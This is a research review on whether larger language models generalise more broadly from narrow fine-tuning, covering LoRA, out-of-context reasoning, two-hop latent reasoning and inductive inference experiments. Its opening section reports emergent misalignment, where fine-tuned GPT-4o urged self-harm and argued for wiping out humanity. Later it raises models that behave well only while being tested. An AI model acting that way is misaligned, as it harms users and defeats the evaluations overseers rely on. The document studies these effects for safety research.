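# Do larger language models draw broader inferences from narrow training?

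## What counts as a broad inference from narrow training?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and today's models have from about a billion to more than a trillion of them. Developers set the parameters in stages. During pretraining, they run the model on trillions of word fragments and repeatedly adjust the parameters slightly to make the words that actually come next more probable. Fine-tuning is further training on a far smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with the responses the developer wants. A model family is a group of models of different sizes that one developer builds with a similar design and training process. Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, includes versions with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters.

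Narrow fine-tuning trains a model on examples that all come from one small domain or share one format, such as six thousand answers to programming requests or a hundred replies that each name a sports team. It often changes the model's behaviour outside that domain too, although one would naturally expect it to change little beyond the model's programming or its answers about sport. The breadth of the effect is how far outside the training domain the new behaviour appears, measured against how often the model behaved that way before fine-tuning.

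A discovery about harmful training led researchers to ask whether larger models draw broader inferences. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. On questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves or argued for wiping out humanity. Giordani (2025) recounts in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that training on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational, had no such effect. Broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples is called emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and got the same result from bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. If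 harmful training spreads because models in general draw wide conclusions from narrow data, and if larger models draw wider ones, the problem should get worse as models grow. Direct evidence on whether it does is split. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between size and emergent misalignment across 13 models, while *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relationship across eight. This is why researchers are interested in harmless effects that follow the same general pattern.

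### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. For a model like GPT-3, with 175 billion of them, each fine-tuned copy is another 175 billion numbers to store. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which most of the experiments on emergent misalignment in open models now use. Most of a model's parameters sit in weight matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the signal passing through a layer. Take one such matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it and adds a correction:

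W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product has the same shape as W₀. Training changes only A and B. Since B starts at zero, the model is identical to the original at the first step. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune other training settings when r changes.

The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction BA can have. At r = 1, every row of BA is a multiple of the same row, so the whole change to the matrix lies along one direction. Rank also determines how far the number of trainable parameters falls, from dk to r(d + k). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 32, that is about 262,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6%. At a fixed rank, a larger matrix has more trainable parameters, but they make up a smaller share of its total.

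A correction this small seems to be enough for the effects at issue. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. LoRA learned just as well on small and medium-sized datasets, provided it was applied to all the layers, and fell behind only when the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold. Narrow fine-tuning datasets are small, so they should fall within that limit.

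That comparison measured prediction error, though, and two methods can fit the same data equally well while differing elsewhere. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure. The nominal rank r is also only an upper limit, and training often uses far fewer dimensions, according to *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* (Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping). So a LoRA result at rank 32 is evidence about full fine-tuning, but it doesn't establish that full fine-tuning would give the same result.

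### Five kinds of inference

Much of the work on this subject uses the term "out-of-context reasoning." Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines it as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning without that reasoning appearing in the prompt or the output. One of his examples is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela," without writing out the year, has combined two facts internally. In the fine-tuning experiments, the relevant information is in the training data but not in the test prompt.

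In the simplest case, a model learns a stated fact in training and then acts on it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. The descriptions stated, in separate sentences, that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. The training set contained no examples of Pangolin answering in German. The researchers then asked the models how Latent AI's chatbot would answer a question about the weather, and counted only replies in German as correct. Accuracy was around zero when the training set repeated the same descriptions, and rose only when the researchers added paraphrases.

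In other experiments, the model must infer a hidden rule from scattered examples. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained a model on distances between a place labelled "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. A single distance only places the city somewhere on a circle, but thousands together identify it as Paris. The fine-tuned model could name the city's country and its typical food, although no training example mentioned either.

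A model can also describe a habit that its training only demonstrated, an ability researchers call behavioural self-awareness. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated a set-up from earlier that year in which the training examples show only choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. The model picks risk when asked afterwards whether it prefers risk or safety. In their runs, every scored response described the habit correctly, even when they trained only a rank-1 correction in a single layer. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this with the City 50337 result, which seems right because in both cases the model infers a pattern that no single example states, though here the pattern is in its own responses.

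Another kind of broad inference is a persona shift, where a stylistic quirk in the training data changes who the model seems to be. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists a case in which training on outdated bird names can produce a model that answers as if it lived in the nineteenth century. The data don't require that conclusion, since they are equally consistent with a modern speaker who uses old names for birds.

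In the strangest results, a model acquires a trait from unrelated data. For example, a model trained on strings of numbers written by another model can acquire that model's preference for a particular animal. "Inference" may be too strong a word for this, since a human reader could not work out the animal from the numbers.

Narrow training can also change a model's answers broadly without any recognisable inference. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model on 98 answers naming teams from coastal US states, and another on 99 naming teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative. Both copies did move away from the original model on political questions, but in similar ways, becoming more supportive of both gun rights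 and abortion. Terry suggests that the training may have taught the models to voice opinions of any kind, or made them less coherent. A shift on distant questions therefore does not by itself show that the model drew a conclusion from its data.

Any claim that models draw broad inferences from narrow training has to account for cases where they miss an inference that looks trivial. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts with the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When asked who composed the piece, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time, but when the question started from the name, its accuracy was 0.1%. Models of this kind can easily reverse a fact given in their prompt, so the logic is not too hard for them. The model failed because training on a fact in one direction did not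 enable it to answer in the other.

### Measuring breadth

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a small model on 500 cooking questions, with every answer recommending the cheapest ingredient. Before and after the fine-tuning, it asks the model the same 200 questions about travel, clothes and furniture, and a judge (usually another language model with written marking instructions) counts the answers that recommend the cheapest option. If the count rises from 30 (a base rate of 15%) to 100 (50%), fine-tuning on the cooking questions has raised the behaviour outside cooking by 35 percentage points.

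Now suppose a larger model goes from 60% to 85% under the same training. By final rates the larger model looks broader, at 85% against 50%. Subtract the base rates and the smaller one does, with a rise of 35 points against 25. Domingues and colleagues go a step further and divide the rise by the room that was left for it:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

That gives 0.41 for the small model and 0.63 for the large one, and the order flips back. None of these conventions is wrong, but the choice among them can reverse a size trend, so a reported trend means little without the base rates.

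When a question has one right answer, researchers can score responses by exact match instead of using a judge model. The reversal experiments did this, counting a response as correct only if it contained the expected words. Exact match is biased against long answers. When the training facts put the name first, accuracy in the trained direction was only 50%, partly because a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. Open-ended behaviour needs a judge model, and its scores are imprecise. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) scored 200 responses by hand and found a rank correlation of about 0.6 with their judge model's scores.

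The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of judge. The first report on emergent misalignment found the often-repeated rate of 20% on eight questions that the team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

Comparing a model with a base rate is not enough, because any fine-tuning may change its behavior slightly. The better studies therefore also train a control on the same prompts with ordinary answers, and they discard gibberish. Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on 19 unnamed mathematical functions. To measure how often it would give a function's definition by luck, they asked it about a different function and counted how often the first one's definition came up anyway. A model that picked definitions at random would give that definition 1 time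 in 19.

Test prompts vary in how far they fall outside the training domain. Li and colleagues measured this distance by comparing a model's internal activity on each test prompt, before harmful fine-tuning, with its average activity on the training prompts. After the fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average drew more harmful answers, and the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary, predictable generalisation, and they reject the popular account in which the model switches to an evil persona. Even if they are wrong to reject that account, a test set close to the training data will make any effect look broader.

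### Three things called "scale"

In claims that an effect "grows with scale", "scale" can mean parameter count, the computation and data used in pretraining, or general capability, which is how well the model performs across many tasks. These tend to rise together within a model family, so comparing Gemma 3 at 4 and 12 billion parameters cannot show which one causes a difference. The comparison does hold the developer's training recipe roughly constant.

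A larger model is not always more capable than a smaller one from a different family or year. Developers improve their data and methods, so a recent small model can outperform an older one several times its size, and two models with equal parameter counts may have been trained on very different amounts of text. Treutlein and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 to get evidence about model size. GPT-4 did better, but it was also newer and more capable, and OpenAI did not publish a parameter count for either model at release. Their result is probably safer to read as evidence about capability than about size.

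Researchers comparing models by size must also decide which parameters to count. Mixture-of-experts models contain many parallel sub-networks but send each word fragment through only a few of them, so they use far fewer parameters at a time than they contain. Schreiber and Goldstein use the total because, they argue, all the parameters may influence what emerges in fine-tuning. For GPT-4o, they had to rely on an outside estimate of 200 billion.

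The eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested show how much family and release year can matter. The average shift towards harmful behaviour was almost the same in Gemma 3 at 4 billion parameters (0.217) as at 12 billion (0.220), and in Qwen3 it was slightly smaller at 32 billion than at 8 billion. Differences between families were far larger. Ministral 3, with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.565, nearly twice the figure for a 70-billion Llama model. The two most recent releases, Gemma 4 (0.079) and Qwen3.8 (0.001), had the smallest shifts, though both are larger than Ministral 3. Qwen3.8's near-zero score may not reflect size or capability at all, because only 16 of its 64 layers use standard attention, and in the other 48 the team's LoRA set-up did not train the part that mixes information between words.

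## Do larger models act better on facts they were only told in training?

In September 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that larger models acted on facts from their training data more often than smaller ones did. They were concerned about safety testing. Pretraining data includes papers and code that describe how laboratories test language models. A model that connected those descriptions to its own situation might behave well during a test and differently afterwards, even if the prompt didn't mention a test. The team wanted to forecast when this ability might appear as models grow, and used the invented chatbots as a simplified version of the problem.

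### The chatbot experiments

Each of the seven chatbots has one task. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The other three answer incorrectly, pick out a name or label the sentiment of a text. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot. They then gave the model a chatbot's name and a user's question, with no hint of the task, and scored the reply. Across 100 questions per chatbot, the best accuracy was 6%. GPT-3 scored 2% without the fine-tuning, and the team attributed the difference to noise in the automatic scoring of one task.

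Next they had ChatGPT write 300 versions of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Accuracy rose to 17%. Real pretraining data also contains the same fact in many wordings, so this is probably the fairer test.

The team then added three more chatbots, with descriptions and 50 worked examples of each. These examples could teach the model that descriptions predict behaviour without showing it any of the seven tasks under test. Examples without paraphrases didn't help. With both, the largest GPT-3 reached 37% accuracy. The team used this set-up to compare sizes, training four GPT-3 models and two from LLaMA-1, an early open family from Meta. The table gives accuracy on the standard prompt. The LLaMA-1 averages are calculated from the per-task scores.

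| Model | Parameters | All seven tasks | Quokka's fixed phrase | Opposites | Calling codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | 0.4 billion | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3 babbage | 1.3 billion | 14% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3 curie | 6.7 billion | 29% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 175 billion | 37% | 100% | 70% | 60% |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 billion | 22% | 76% | 51% | 0% |
| LLaMA-1 | 13 billion | 23% | 98% | 31% | 0% |

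The GPT-3 trend looks solid. The average rises with each increase in model size, the largest model came first under all seven variants of the prompt, and Berglund and colleagues found the same pattern on a separate set of tasks that they chose by an automatic procedure. They describe performance as improving with size in LLaMA-1 too, but its average rises by only about one point, and the smaller model was better at opposites. The two LLaMA-1 models also differ in size by less than a factor of two, so comparing them gives weak evidence either way.

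Quokka's task also inflates the small models' average, because its description contains the exact words the model has to produce and repeating memorised text is enough. Without that task, the two smallest GPT-3 models average about 2% on the remaining six tasks and the largest averages 25%. Even the largest scored roughly zero at answering in German on this prompt.

### Recalling a fact and acting on it

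Berglund and colleagues tested whether the small models had learned the descriptions. They asked for the description instead of the behaviour, using 50 prompts that were absent from training, and checked the replies for keywords. With enough paraphrases, even the smallest model recalled the descriptions about as well as the largest, though larger models needed less data to do so. The small models were still worse at acting on the descriptions. A small model could report that Aardvark gives calling codes but fail to give one when prompted as Aardvark.

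With more training data, small models caught up on recalling the facts, but much less on acting on them. This suggests that the trend with size isn't only due to small models failing to memorise the facts, because more data would then have removed it.

Some of the trend reflects ordinary skill at the tasks, so it doesn't by itself show that larger models are better at applying what they have stored. To act as Aardvark, a model has to retrieve the description, treat it as an instruction and know the calling code. A model with 0.4 billion parameters may never have learned the code for Zimbabwe, and small models also did worse when the instruction was in the prompt.

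In a harder version, the prompt identified the chatbot only by its maker or another alias, so the model had to combine facts from two documents. The best average was 9%, from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 model. Most of the success was on the German task, where one wording of the prompt led GPT-3 to reply in German to most questions. That is hard to explain unless the model had combined the two facts, since the prompt was in English and shared no keywords with the description. Without the German task, accuracy was near zero under most wordings. The result shows that a model can sometimes combine facts from two documents, but it is weak evidence about the effect of size.

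Two further experiments, each on a single model size, tested what else models could do with such descriptions. In one, two fictitious news sources disagreed about what each chatbot did, and worked examples for some chatbots showed which source was right. When one source was right 75% of the time, GPT-3 gave that source's description for 92% of the remaining chatbots. GPT-3 only had to recall the task, not perform it.

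The other experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The team asked the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 model to write film reviews as Pangolin. Each review could earn up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 points for being in German, which the prompt never mentioned. A copy trained on descriptions of Pangolin found the German bonus quickly and ended with an average reward of 9.16. A copy trained on the same data without those descriptions never found it and levelled off at 0.94. So even a fact that rarely changes a model's behaviour at first can strongly affect it if later training rewards acting on that fact.

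### Stated facts against examples

Three months later, a second study found a much weaker size trend. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, trained models on short profiles of teachers from different countries. In half of their runs, about 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and about 80% of those from African countries were women; in the other half, they reversed this. They left some countries out of the profiles and added statements about those countries that contradicted the pattern, for example that almost all teachers in Italy are women. They prompted the model for a teacher from Italy and measured how much the statements changed the odds of "Female" against "Male".

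The statements shifted the odds even in the smallest model. Across four GPT-3 models ranging from 0.4 to 175 billion parameters, the shifts in the logarithm of the odds were 0.31, 0.18, 0.36 and 0.52, from smallest to largest. This means the statements multiplied the odds by about 1.4 in the smallest model and 1.7 in the largest. When the training data also included accurate statements about countries in the profiles, the shifts in the smallest and largest models were nearly equal, at 0.61 and 0.64. In Llama 2, the shift was larger at 7 billion parameters (1.46) than at 13 billion (0.99). Based on the chatbot results, Meinke and Evans had expected larger models to rely more on statements and less on examples, but they didn't find strong evidence for this.

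The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Accuracy on the chatbot tasks rises only when a fact changes the model's reply, while the odds on the teacher task shift even when a fact has only a slight effect. Writing "Female" also takes no skill, so a large model has no advantage in carrying out the instruction. The teacher data also included examples that pointed against the statements, whereas nothing in the chatbot data contradicted the descriptions. If task skill accounts for a good part of the chatbot trend, the trend on the teacher task should be flatter.

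One variant hints at an effect of size beyond skill. The prompt named a capital city instead of the country, so the model had to connect Rome, for example, with a statement about Italy. The shift was about 0.1 in each of the three smaller GPT-3 models and 0.31 in the largest. But when the statements named only cities and the prompt named the country, there was no trend (0.18 in the smallest and 0.22 in the largest). It's hard to see why size should help in only one direction, so the apparent effect may be noise.

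### Two steps without writing them down

The capital-city variant and the two-document chatbot task both require the model to combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. Researchers have studied this ability more directly with two-hop questions, like the one about the Nobel Prize in the year Taylor Swift was born. The unnamed item that links the two facts, in this case the year, is called the bridge entity. Most models answer easily if they can write the bridge entity down first. This section is about latent tests, in which the model must answer immediately.

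Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, measured the two steps separately in Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They ran 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To see whether the model identified the bridge, Stevie Wonder in this example, they checked whether its internal state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" pointed more strongly to him than it did when the prompt mentioned another song. In the best layer, the success rate rose with model size, from 71% of prompts at 7 billion parameters to 72% at 13 billion and 78% at 70 billion, compared with 50% by chance.

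To test whether the model used the bridge, the team shifted its internal state further towards Stevie Wonder. If the model uses that information, its answer should move closer to the one it gives when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. It did for 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts as model size increased. Of 52 question types, the number with strong evidence of this step fell from 10 to 7 to 5, while the number with strong evidence of identifying the bridge rose from 18 to 25 to 34. Yang and colleagues tracked only one route through the network, so their figures may understate how often the models combine facts. Still, the finding resembles the gap in the chatbot experiments between recalling a description, which small models could do, and using it. In this study, though, larger models were better only at retrieval.

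Other work also suggests that the difficulty comes after the model identifies the bridge. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that six models, from 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, identify the bridge in their early layers. It seems, then, that the information is usually present but later layers often fail to use it.

One weakness of questions about real facts, however, is that the model may have seen the whole answer in pretraining. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 familiar chains of facts, including one from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris. The models knew nearly all the individual facts and answered 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions correctly. But a model can easily associate the Eiffel Tower with Paris without going through France.

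### The two-hop curse

Invented facts remove that problem. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 pairs of facts of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models on these facts, with each fact written in 30 ways. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the combined question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?) and its answer, to show the models what to do. They then asked the models the combined question for the other 243 pairs.

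Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o had all learned the individual facts, and they answered well when allowed to write out the intermediate step. When they could not write it out, their accuracy was at chance level, a failure researchers call the two-hop curse. GPT-4o was a frontier model at the time, but any advantage it had in size or capability made no difference.

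Balesni and colleagues tried two fixes on Llama 3. A transformer processes its layers in order, so if it stores the fact about Hay in an earlier layer than the fact about Russ, it retrieves the name Hay too late to look up the city. The first fix was to train the marriages into the early layers and the birthplaces into later ones. The second added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge internally. Neither produced correct answers. Storage order couldn't have been the whole explanation, since random placement would put the facts in the right order about half the time.

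The same model did combine facts under easier conditions. It scored above zero when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also succeeded when only one fact was new. For example, the team taught it that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language, which the model had to answer from what it already knew about Scala. It recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the existing ones about 65% of the time, and it got about 20% of the combined questions right. This shows that models can do latent two-step reasoning, because the invented person could not have appeared in pretraining. But the reasoning often fails, since a model that combined its facts without error would score close to 65%. The team ran this version only on Llama 3 8B and left open how the ability changes with size.

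GPT-3's occasional German replies don't fit this account well, because the model learned that Latent owns Pangolin and that Pangolin replies in German from separate fine-tuning documents. The results may differ because replying in German is a familiar behaviour while "Showing" is an arbitrary name for a city, but the two experiments weren't designed to be compared.

Models can also fail when both facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion word fragments, on a puzzle of seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three stated that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asked for a birth year that required combining two of these facts. None of the models reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Llama 3 8B did better on prompted facts with the same number of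 parameters and much longer pretraining, so the difference may come more from data than from size, though the questions were also different.

### Stored as an answer

Researchers now have a fairly specific explanation of why fine-tuned facts are so hard to use. Balesni and colleagues had speculated that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce the word "Hay", and that the internal state suited to producing a word may not be suited to looking up facts about it. Shi (2026) tested a similar idea in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Shi changed a fact the model already had, for example a person's citizenship to Japan, and then asked who the head of state of that person's country was.

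After ordinary fine-tuning, the models could state the new fact nearly every time but answered only about 30% of such questions correctly, compared with about half when using their original knowledge. Many of their wrong answers repeated the new fact itself, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state. Shi then took the original model's internal state as it read "Japan" in a neutral sentence and inserted it at the point in the question where the fine-tuned model should have represented Japan. This change alone raised accuracy from between 21% and 28% to between 35% and 55%, depending on the model. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. So the fine-tuned models could still look up a country's head of state but lacked a usable representation of the country.

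Shi turned this into a training method by adding a term that pulls the model's internal state for "this person's country" towards its state for reading "Japan". Without any practice on two-step questions, the models then answered 62% to 71% of the questions correctly, more than they had with their original knowledge. The method also worked at 14 billion parameters.

Larger models should escape the two-hop curse if it comes from weak reasoning. But if it comes from how fine-tuning stores a fact, a larger model trained the same way could store the fact just as badly, which would fit GPT-4o's failure. The second explanation is only plausible, because Shi's models were all small and their intermediate answers were real countries and people, not invented ones like Hay. It also can't explain why three of the seven chatbot tasks became so much easier for larger GPT-3 models, unless acting on one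 description avoids the problem. It may well avoid it, because when the prompt names Aardvark, the model has no intermediate answer to find.

### Newer models

Recent models are much better at combining facts from pretraining without writing out their reasoning. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions that join unrelated facts, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year (1900 + the atomic number of technetium). Such combinations are unlikely to appear in any training document, and always guessing the most common answer would score under 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini also got 34% of the three-step questions right. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance.

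For the Opus and Gemini scores, Greenblatt followed each question with the numbers from 1 to 300, which add no information but give the model more positions at which to compute before it answers. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-step questions and Opus 4 scored 17%. Hidden reasoning may also have raised Gemini's scores, because Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's written reasoning. Greenblatt discarded any reply that came back with reasoning attached, and estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had badly inflated the result.

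The choice of facts also mattered. Opus 4's score rose to 52% on a subset of better-known facts, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell slightly. Opus 4 also did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, which knew 99.7% of the individual facts, so newer models in the same line don't always do better, and knowing the facts isn't enough to do well.

As with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a comparison across generations and developers is better evidence about capability than about size. Among the studies here that compare sizes within one family, the Llama 2 experiments give the most direct evidence on using a bridge, and they showed no improvement up to 70 billion parameters. Size may begin to help beyond that point, or better pretraining may explain the improvement across generations and developers.

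Greenblatt's questions also don't change the evidence for the original chatbot result. They test facts that appear many times in pretraining data, in many contexts, whereas Pangolin's habits came from a few hundred sentences of fine-tuning. GPT-4o did no better than models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at combining two facts learned in fine-tuning. The evidence that larger models act more readily on a single stated fact still comes mainly from four GPT-3 models from 2020, and the teacher experiment found a much weaker trend in the same four models.

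## Can a model infer a hidden rule from scattered examples, and does size help?

In the chatbot and two-hop experiments, the training data stated every fact outright. Treutlein and colleagues ran a harder test, which was whether a model could infer a missing fact from indirect evidence scattered across its training data. They call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. It matters for safety because a developer might delete a dangerous fact from the training data, such as a step in making a pathogen, but leave indirect evidence of it in other documents.

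In each of the five tasks, all the training examples depend on some hidden information, such as the identity of a city or the bias of a coin. A single example should not reveal it, but the full set determines it. The test questions look different from the training examples, and the model can answer them reliably only if it has learned the hidden information. As in other tests of out-of-context reasoning, the prompt includes no training examples and the model writes out no reasoning.

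### From distances to Paris

For the city task, the team gave random five-digit labels to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They compared each one with 500 known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. For every pair, they calculated the distance, randomly added or subtracted up to 200 kilometres, converted about half the results to miles and rounded to the nearest hundred. One example puts City 50337 at 11,800 kilometres from Santiago. Other examples give a compass direction, such as City 50337 being north of Kinshasa. Two types of question with five wordings each produce 5,000 examples per city, plus 45 that compare the unnamed cities with one another or themselves.

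Because of the noise and rounding, the Santiago example only places the city within a ring about 500 kilometres wide. A second ring, centred on Kinshasa, crosses the first in two patches. A third distance usually shows which patch contains the city, and the rest of the examples average out the noise.

Training adjusts the model only to predict each distance better, not to do this geometry. But the model can already roughly estimate how far Paris is from Santiago and Kinshasa, so treating "City 50337" as another name for Paris would improve thousands of predictions at once. Evans suggests that some of the reasoning in such cases happens during training, as the model learns to compress the data.

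After one pass through the data, GPT-3.5 predicted the distance to other faraway cities with an average error of 283 kilometres. When asked which city a label stood for, it gave the right name 56% of the time. It also had to pick a typical food from five options, where the wrong ones came from neighbouring countries. In one question about Paris, the correct answer was boeuf bourguignon and the wrong options included beef Wellington. GPT-3.5 gave the correct food a probability of 57% on average, compared with 20% for a random guess.

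A model might also say "Paris" because Paris is a common answer to questions about cities. To rule this out, the team checked how often each name came up for the other labels. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the fine-tuned model with the original. They noticed that models tend to choose the country that lies in the middle of the other options. This would have made France too easy to pick from a list of its neighbours, so they used countries around Belgium instead. The fine-tuned model still consistently beat the baselines.

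The set-up helped the model in two ways. Every prompt began with an instruction explaining that a GPS company gives real cities ID numbers, so the model didn't have to work out what kind of thing City 50337 was. The hidden cities were also famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even if the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. It seems to find a well-known city that roughly fits the distances, which is less impressive than locating an arbitrary point on the map.

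### Coins, functions and parity

The coin task requires the model to combine far more examples, because each example shows only one flip. Two of the four coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time in half of the training runs and 80% in the other half. Telling a 70% bias from an 80% bias with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

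When the team asked which of the two biases a coin had, every model favoured 80%. But the models trained on 80% coins favoured it more strongly, and the team could use this difference to correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The overall preference for 80% may come from the training, since the models exaggerated the biases they saw and gave heads a probability above 90% for a coin that landed heads 80% of the time.

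In the function task, GPT-3.5 learned 19 arithmetic functions with random six-letter names. About half of its 96,000 training examples gave one function's output for one input. It could write a correct definition for most of the simple functions, but it struggled with those that multiply and then add, such as 3x + 2. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. It had apparently learned that the function adds a small number, but not which one. In a separate run it did well with unusual functions such as x + 883, which suggests that it wasn't just recognising formulas it had often seen in pretraining.

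GPT-3.5 was much weaker at combining functions. The team trained it on combinations of eight of the functions and tested it on combinations of the others. It beat the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one function to the output of another, and by 20% when it had to add or subtract two outputs. As with two-hop questions, learning each piece did not make the model good at combining them.

Names like "City 50337" may give a model something to attach its conclusions to, so the team designed a task without such names. Each training run used two of five possible functions. Each example showed three inputs with their outputs from one of the two functions, chosen at random. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. It did better than the baseline at choosing the two functions from a list of all five, but it was still poor at this.

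The parity task used eight variables, each equal to 0 or 1. Each training example named four to six variables and showed whether their sum was odd or even. After training, GPT-3.5 gave a variable's correct value an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. This task is a less pure test of combining examples than the others, because the same variable could appear more than once in a sum. In A + A + B + B + C, the pairs cancel and the result reveals C. Based on how the team sampled the variables, about 6% of the examples should reduce to a single variable. The model could work out that variable from one example, though it would still have to do the cancelling.

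The team also tested GPT-3.5 with up to 200 training examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them. It did worse on average than the fine-tuned version in every task, and it essentially failed with cities, coins and parity. Fine-tuning used far more examples, but increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little or no difference. This makes it unlikely that the fine-tuned models were recalling a few training examples during the test and working out the rule from them.

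### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The team repeated four of the tasks with GPT-4, using the same data and training settings. They skipped the function task because of the cost.

| Task | Fine-tuned copies (GPT-3.5, GPT-4) | GPT-4 on the training task | GPT-4 on questions about the hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 10, 5 | Better: error of about 180 km against 280 km | Much better |
| Coins | 24, 8 | No better | Much better at telling biased coins from fair ones, which GPT-3.5 could not do; no better at giving the exact bias |
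| Functions | 10, none | Not tested | Not tested |
| Two unnamed functions | 20, 10 | No better | Better |
| Parity | 10, 5 | No better | Better |

GPT-4 consistently outperformed GPT-3.5. A closer fit to the training data can't explain most of this advantage, because GPT-4 fitted the data better only in the city task. The team also chose the training settings using GPT-3.5 alone, so any advantage from them should have gone to GPT-3.5.

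But this doesn't show that size caused the improvement. OpenAI fine-tuned both models on its own systems, and Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture and the fine-tuning method could differ between them. They also attribute part of the gap on the coin task to GPT-4's better general reasoning. In one coin question, for example, the model had to bet either 25 or 75 on heads. To answer well, it had to know which side the coin favoured and then work out which bet was better. A model that had learned the bias could still choose the wrong bet.

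The size difference is also unknown. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) treats estimating a closed model's parameter count from its behaviour as a research problem.

### Open models

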